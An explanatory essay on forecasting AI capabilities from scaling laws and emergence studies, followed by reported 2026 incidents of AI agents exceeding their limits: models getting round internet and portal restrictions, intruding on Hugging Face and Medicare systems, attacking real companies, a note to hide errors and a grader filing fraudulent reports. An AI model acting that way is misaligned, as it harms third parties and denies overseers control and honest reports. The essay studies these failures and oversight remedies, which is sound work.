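If dangerous prompts are at most ten times as common in use as in the test, a developer can roughly compensate by forecasting for ten times as many prompts. But the developer has to justify the figure of ten, and a new kind of use has no past prompts from which to estimate it. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that developers can revise the forecast as real prompts arrive and act before the worst ones appear. Each forecast then has to extrapolate less far, provided that the danger grows gradually enough for near misses to come before serious failures.

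## How well the abilities of future systems can be forecast

A developer can replay conversations with a model only after training it, when any dangerous abilities are already present. Developers and governments would like to know earlier what a system will be able to do. They can forecast average performance fairly well over a limited range, but they have been much worse at predicting when a particular ability will arrive. Safety decisions usually depend on particular abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended computer.

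### Loss as a power of compute

The most dependable forecasts concern a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this over a large sample of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and found that their loss followed a simple formula, known as a scaling law:

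L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and C₀ is a constant that researchers estimate from the data. The formula assumes that developers divide the compute well between a larger model and more text. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

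Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero. Later versions of the law, such as the one in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), add a floor L∞:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Nobody can measure the floor directly, which limits how far ahead the law is useful. The table compares two invented curves, with floors of 2 and 1.

| Compute (arbitrary units) | Loss = 2 + 2C^(−0.1) | Loss = 1 + 3C^(−0.0613) |
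|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.59 | 3.61 |
| 100 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| 1 million | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| 10 billion | 2.20 | 1.73 |

A researcher whose experiments covered only the first three rows could hardly tell the curves apart, even though the curves give very different forecasts for much larger models.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real models. They used models with 4 to 34 million parameters (adjustable weights) to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. Their success depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. With 4 combinations of settings for each model size, they found no law relating size to loss. With 256, they found an accurate one, which held over about one order of magnitude. Beyond that range, fits to separate samples of training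 runs diverged, mainly because they implied different floors for the loss.

Poor tuning may also have contributed to an expensive mistake by Kaplan and colleagues, who had concluded that models should grow much faster than the amount of text used to train them. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, so developers had been training their early language models on too little text.

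### From a smooth loss to a sudden jump

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one task contributes very little to it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. One of its examples is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Someone who had seen only the smallest versions would have had little reason to expect the last result.

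In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the term "emergent abilities". As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains their definition, models perform no better than chance on a task until they reach a certain scale, and then do much better.

A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these jumps might be a mirage created by how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. The score is then p^10. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1 to 3 to 35 per cent, and at 0.99 it reaches 90 per cent. GPT-3's progress also looks less sudden when measured per digit. If each sum had a three-digit answer and the model got each digit right independently, its accuracy per digit rose from below 22 per cent to 43 and then 93 per cent.

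Even when researchers know how a multiple-choice test is scored, they can't calculate a model's score from the probability it gives to the right answer alone. They also need to forecast the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 3 per cent and a wrong one 2 per cent, and a larger model gives them 6 and 7 per cent. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability but picks the wrong one.

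Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how closely performance on a set of school science questions rose with compute. For about 90 per cent of the questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75. When they compared the right answer's probability with those of the wrong answers, the correlation was that high for only 40 per cent of the questions.

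### What later work settled about emergence

Some jumps remain even with a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, begins to improve only once a model's loss falls below a certain level. This happens whether researchers count correct answers or measure the probability of the correct one. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises a statistic used in the mirage argument. Under that statistic's threshold, scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent from four models of increasing size would not count as a jump.

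*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reconciles the two sides. Researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights, among other things. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share in the successful group rose gradually with model size. A researcher with one model per size would see a sudden jump at the first size whose model happened to be in that group. The two groups remained when the team replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error.

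Chance also affects when an ability appears during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes. At the two largest sizes, every run learned a simple repetition task, while some smaller models never did. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying these attention patterns into a slightly earlier version of the model gave it most of the ability. However, the researchers identified the patterns only after the ability had appeared, so the method doesn't yet give advance warning.

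Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. Some jumps come from the scoring, but others are real, and in those cases the chance that a training run succeeds may still change smoothly. The evidence comes from small models, because nobody can afford hundreds of training runs for a large one. A company that can afford to train its flagship model only once will see only one outcome, and even a perfect forecast might give it only a probability, such as a 60 per cent chance that the model will learn a particular skill.

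Progress on individual tasks is often irregular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on who ran the experiment. On a test of common sense, one team's models improved smoothly as their loss fell, while the performance of another team's models went up and down.

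### The best scores at a given level of compute

An average trend says little about how capable the best model might be, which matters more for safety. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated the upper edge of performance from about 7,000 models and six tests. For each test they fitted a curve of the form

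q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the compute that went into the initial training, before developers refined the model. They chose y₀, H, a and b so that about 98 per cent of models score below the curve, which rises with compute and then levels off. For 10^24 operations, the edge is 83 per cent on a test of following instructions, 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems and 42 per cent on graduate-level science questions.

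To see whether the edge moves over time, the researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and compared it with models from the next, usually three months later. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent, but in mathematics the edge kept rising.

This is good evidence that the curve is stable over short periods, but it doesn't make the curve a firm upper bound. If 96 per cent of models fall below it instead of 98, twice as many as expected exceed it. The comparison over time also covered only compute levels already in the earlier data, so it didn't test forecasts for larger models. The curve describes models built so far, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a new kind of training or design could raise it.

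### Forecasts for particular tests and questions

When every early version of a model scores close to zero on a hard test, those scores can't be used to forecast later improvement. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead show the model an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step. They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published many intermediate versions, by predicting its scores on ten tests at training step 1.4 million from the first 80,000 steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute.

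The new method wasn't best on every test. On one set of science questions it was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact. Patel and colleagues also made these forecasts for only one model, on fairly easy multiple-choice tests, so they don't know whether the method can predict how a larger model or an agent will perform.

A forecast is more useful if it comes with a measure of its uncertainty. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, predict a range of likely scores for a model instead of a single number. They assume that each family of models has its own starting level in four skills, including mathematics and following instructions, and that each skill grows with the logarithms of the model's size and the amount of training text. After fitting this to data on 285 models, they predicted the scores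 of models they had held back from the fitting. Nearly all the actual scores fell inside the 95 per cent ranges.

However, the data included smaller models from the same families, so the method already had a good deal of information about each family. A new design would be harder to predict. The ranges were also wide on graduate-level science questions and on reasoning through long stories, where scores don't rise neatly with model size.

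*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, predicts whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. It rates each question on 18 scales for demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. A model whose reasoning is at level 3 will therefore probably fail a question that needs level 5. In tests with 15 models and 63 tasks, predictions from these ratings were more accurate than predictions from the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks. The method helps people decide when to trust a model they already have. To use it for a future model, someone would first have to forecast the model's level on each scale, but 18 forecasts may be easier to make than one for every task.

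### Forecasting the frontier

Models eventually get nearly everything right on older tests, so no single test can track progress for long. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

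At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take about four months, but Astra had come out only two months earlier. If Astra was on the trend, a forecaster who extended the line would have been two or three points too low, which is a small error for a forecast of overall ability. One release above the line isn't enough to establish that progress has become faster, although OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new score about a week later. But nobody could have used the line to predict which problems a model scoring 174 would solve that a model scoring 169 couldn't.

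Forecasts about mathematics have been much further off. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the record was then about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, and the actual figure was 50.3 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

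Progress in research mathematics was also surprising, as AI systems refuted hardness conjectures that experts had relied on for decades. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had estimated that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

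These examples all come from mathematics, so they don't establish that forecasters always underestimate progress. Mathematics is also the subject in which Zhang and colleagues found the upper edge moving most clearly. New training methods may have raised mathematical ability faster than growth in compute alone would suggest, and a forecaster who looked only at compute would have missed that.

### Whether limiting compute limits ability

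Governments could cap training compute to limit what models can do, but the cap would become looser as developers learned to do more with the same compute. The stable edge on four of Zhang and colleagues' tests suggests that a cap might still work for a while for some abilities. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after five years a cap of 10^24 operations would allow models that would take 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train today. To hold ability constant, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, and they would need to know how fast efficiency was improving.

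A cap on model size would be even weaker than a cap on compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, over the period they studied, the upper edge of scores for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent on hard mathematics problems, but only from 15 to 52 per cent on a test of academic knowledge. Some of this improvement may come from training small models on more text, which a cap on compute would restrict.

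Neither kind of cap limits how much computation people use to run a finished model, and models often do better when they can reason for longer or try repeatedly. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 1 per cent of attempts and can tell when it has succeeded. With 300 independent attempts, it has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The cost of running models is also falling quickly. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. If those 300 attempts cost $1 million today, at that rate they would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. A small criminal group could soon afford an attack that only a government can afford now, even if no one trains a better model.

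Limits on compute could make forecasting easier. If a developer trained each new model with at most ten times the compute of the last one it had thoroughly tested, it would never have to extrapolate very far. A new ability could still appear suddenly at any step, but the developer would have a chance to find it before training a much larger model.

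## Whether unpredicted behaviour can be caught and reversed in time

Forecasts and tests miss some behaviour, so safety also depends on whether people notice it early enough to stop it and repair the damage. In 2026, AI agents did many things their developers had not foreseen. The known harm was mostly small, but developers often took weeks or months to find out about it.

### A model that kept trying

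In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work unaided for very long periods, had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company allowed limited internal use of the model.

Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round it. In one test it had to find a faster way to train a small language model and report the results only on an internal channel. It spent an hour getting past the limits on its internet access, then followed the benchmark's own instructions, which said to post results publicly. In another case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and kept trying after a safeguard blocked it.

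OpenAI's pre-release tests had not revealed this behaviour. Replaying past conversations might have missed it too, since earlier models gave up sooner. OpenAI's safeguards also judged actions one at a time, but each step in a harmful sequence can look acceptable on its own. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can halt it. Stephen Casper of Harvard says in Scientific American that this kind of monitoring should already have been standard.

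When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One command they missed would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

OpenAI could pause the model but couldn't take back the public post. It closed the post quickly, but other people had already used the idea, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The idea was harmless, but dangerous information would have been just as hard to withdraw.

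### Hugging Face and Medicare

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators connected its models to the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several earlier signs the company had missed. The first was on 12 May, when an agent in training left a message for other agents, although they were supposed to work separately. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. By 4 July the agents' activity had caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected system, but its leaders didn't know what the messages meant, and tests resumed.

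Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and a day later they had passwords and keys for its main systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says that its own alarm went off on 19 July and led it to discover its connection to the intrusion. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports instead that OpenAI learned of the hack from Hugging Face. Either way, part of OpenAI had seen warning signs more than seven weeks earlier.

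The Medicare breach took longer to discover. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, refused some of its requests. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent got round the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The files contained aggregate statistics and file names, not patients' records.

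Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australian systems did not detect the breach of the portal, and that the government's investigation will examine why. OpenAI found the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' past behaviour, and told the Australian authorities on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. The company said it spent the intervening month checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

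### Claude models in real systems

The Hugging Face disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found within two days. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests.

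Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The registry's automatic defences removed it in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic initially managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

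In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Manheim and Homewood point out that auditing logs helps only if the audit can identify what happened, and Anthropic's experience shows that this can be hard even with complete records. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and found it encouraging that its newest model had stopped. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. When it reran the newest model from points in the record, the model usually continued the attack, so the earlier stop may have been luck.

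Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier safety reports. But it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that contained mixed evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted bounds, and its audits did not reveal how badly the models would behave in one.

### How late the discoveries came

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet. The table compares that case with the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches and with Anthropic's fourth incident.

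| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Delay | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | January | August or soon after | About 7 months | Entry to outside systems |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days | Non-public files read |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September | At least 67 days | Unauthorised payment |
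| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days | Private data and credentials taken |

OpenAI warns in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* that the published cases don't indicate how often its models misbehave. The incidents' dates don't show that misbehaviour has become rarer since June, either. If discovery takes two or three months, a list compiled in October will leave out many incidents from August and September.

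### Learning from failures

Optimists can point out that people found these failures, studied them and turned them into tests. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, against 31 per cent for the later Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also concluded that it had probably contributed to the behaviour by omitting from Mythos 5's training some tasks that rewarded models for accepting failure. It omitted them partly because staff found the resulting model more usable, and it now regards this as a mistake.

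OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards by blocking internet access during training and testing and monitoring far more of its models' activity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also had an incident during testing, is introducing monitoring that should block harmful agents as they act, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The journalist Alex Heath, quoted on the blog thezvi, reported that OpenAI paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold.

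The improvement in Anthropic's simulation is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Better results on a known failure also don't show that tests will catch new ones.

Pessimists emphasise how late the discoveries came. Trial and error works only if people survive each error, and Yampolskiy argues that people may not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. The companies partly agree. Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots" and expects that misaligned behaviour in more capable systems could cause more extreme harm. Martin quotes a statement from OpenAI that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

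The two sides disagree less about what happened in 2026 than about whether mistakes with later systems will be as easy to recover from. That depends on whether safeguards fail independently, whether people detect harm before it grows, whether they can reverse it, and whether the system works against its overseers.

### Safeguards that fail together

Safeguards, like separately written versions of a program, protect people much less if they tend to fail on the same cases.

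Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One that blocks dangerous actions by programming agents would have stopped Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 but mostly missed the internal model. Another, which reviews records only after the event, would have flagged Opus 4.7 and the internal model but probably missed Mythos 5. Together they would have covered all three.

The second monitor would have missed Mythos 5 because, like the model, it mistook the setting for a simulation. In a similar case, an OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, and Forlini reports that the AI model grading its work marked some of the resulting answers correct. Using one language model to check another therefore gives less protection than their separate error rates suggest. A physical or network barrier is more likely to fail for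 reasons unrelated to the model's mistakes, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents.

### Damage that outruns detection

OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face intrusion after eight days, much sooner than it noticed the Medicare breach. That was still too late, because the agents needed only about a day to get from their first commands on Hugging Face's servers to credentials for its main systems. In the Mythos 5 case, the response was automatic and came within an hour, but 15 systems had already run the package. How fast detection must be depends on what the system can reach.

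People can replace stolen credentials, remove a package and restore deleted records from a backup, but they can't make someone forget what they have read. Where harm is irreversible, people have to stop the action before it is complete, which is why Manheim and Homewood say that preventive oversight ultimately requires control. An alarm prevents harm only if it is connected to something that can halt the system. Developers can also slow the system down. For example, if a bank holds every large payment for a day, a monitor has a day to find a bad one. Such delays also slow down legitimate actions, and they cover only the actions that someone thought to delay.

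### Systems that work against their overseers

Anthropic found no sign that a model in its incidents had tried to hide evidence or had pursued any goal beyond its task. When OpenAI's long-running model got round a safeguard, its messages to the user and its written reasoning both disclosed this. Such a record makes an incident much easier to investigate than it would be if the system had concealed its actions.

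Martin reports that, during development, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes reminding itself to hide errors from users. Forlini writes that on 6 October a model OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. Großmann cites experiments in which training models against a monitor of their reasoning encouraged them to conceal misbehaviour. Training a model to correct the failures a monitor finds can therefore make later failures harder to detect.

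Known incidents also include only those that somebody detected, so a system that successfully hid its actions would not be among them. The 2026 cases are good evidence that people can eventually find and understand careless misbehaviour, but weak evidence that they could do the same with a capable system that was trying to avoid detection.

### Rare failures and groups of agents

Großmann argues that making failures rare isn't enough, because even rare ones add up when people use a system millions of times. One failure can also affect many other systems, especially if agents can copy themselves. Competition may also favour systems that perform well at the expense of safety.

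The number of tasks is not a new difficulty as long as failures stay separate, because a calculation of expected loss already includes it. Spreading is more serious. Suppose that each failure causes R further failures on average before someone stops it. For R below 1, one initial failure leads to an expected total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

In a simple model where each failure causes R others on average, one initial failure leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − R) failures, including the first. That total is 2 if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 20 if R is 0.95. If R is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. Faster detection lowers R because each failure has less time to cause others. Overseers can therefore tolerate rare failures if they keep R well below 1, but when R is close to 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the expected total.

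Großmann also argues that safe agents can combine into an unsafe group. He cites a study by Shen and colleagues, which used models trained to follow the written principles Anthropic uses for Claude. Organisations of several such agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. In the Hugging Face incident, agents with separate tasks divided up the work and shared what they found. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system and paused until another agent set it a deadline and told it to go ahead.

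None of this evidence comes from agents already known to be safe. Großmann acknowledges that the studies he cites don't establish that each agent was perfectly aligned beforehand. The Hugging Face agents weren't, since OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had reinforced complex forms of cheating. The example of two agents each deleting one of two backups shows that the problem is possible in principle, but nobody has measured how common it is among well-behaved agents.

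One reply is that overseers can test the whole group, watch the channels its members share and limit what it can reach, rather than infer its safety from the safety of each member. A secure barrier between the tests and the internet would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face however well they cooperated. Großmann objects that a group's safety doesn't guarantee safe outcomes when groups interact with people and institutions. This objection is stronger because overseers can't put a barrier around a society. For example, agents that each help one citizen comment on a planning decision could together overwhelm the office that reads the comments. His remedy is to keep monitoring the effects and have developers and institutions respond quickly. His argument therefore counts against certifying a system once and for all, but it makes continuing oversight more important.

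### Duties to report surprises

Several governments now require developers to report incidents, which would make little sense if tests before release could predict everything. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

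The European deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of the incident. Under a five-day rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 16 August, 25 days earlier than it did. The Australian government would still have learned of it 59 days after it happened, so reporting duties can't replace faster detection.

Such rules can also miss misbehaviour that does no measurable harm. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed that OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another on a German wiki. The Next Web notes that this episode doesn't clearly fit any of the European categories, although it resembled the early signs of the Hugging Face intrusion. Australia's proposed law would go further, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).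 OpenAI and Anthropic, which could until then choose whether to disclose breaches by their agents, told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report them.
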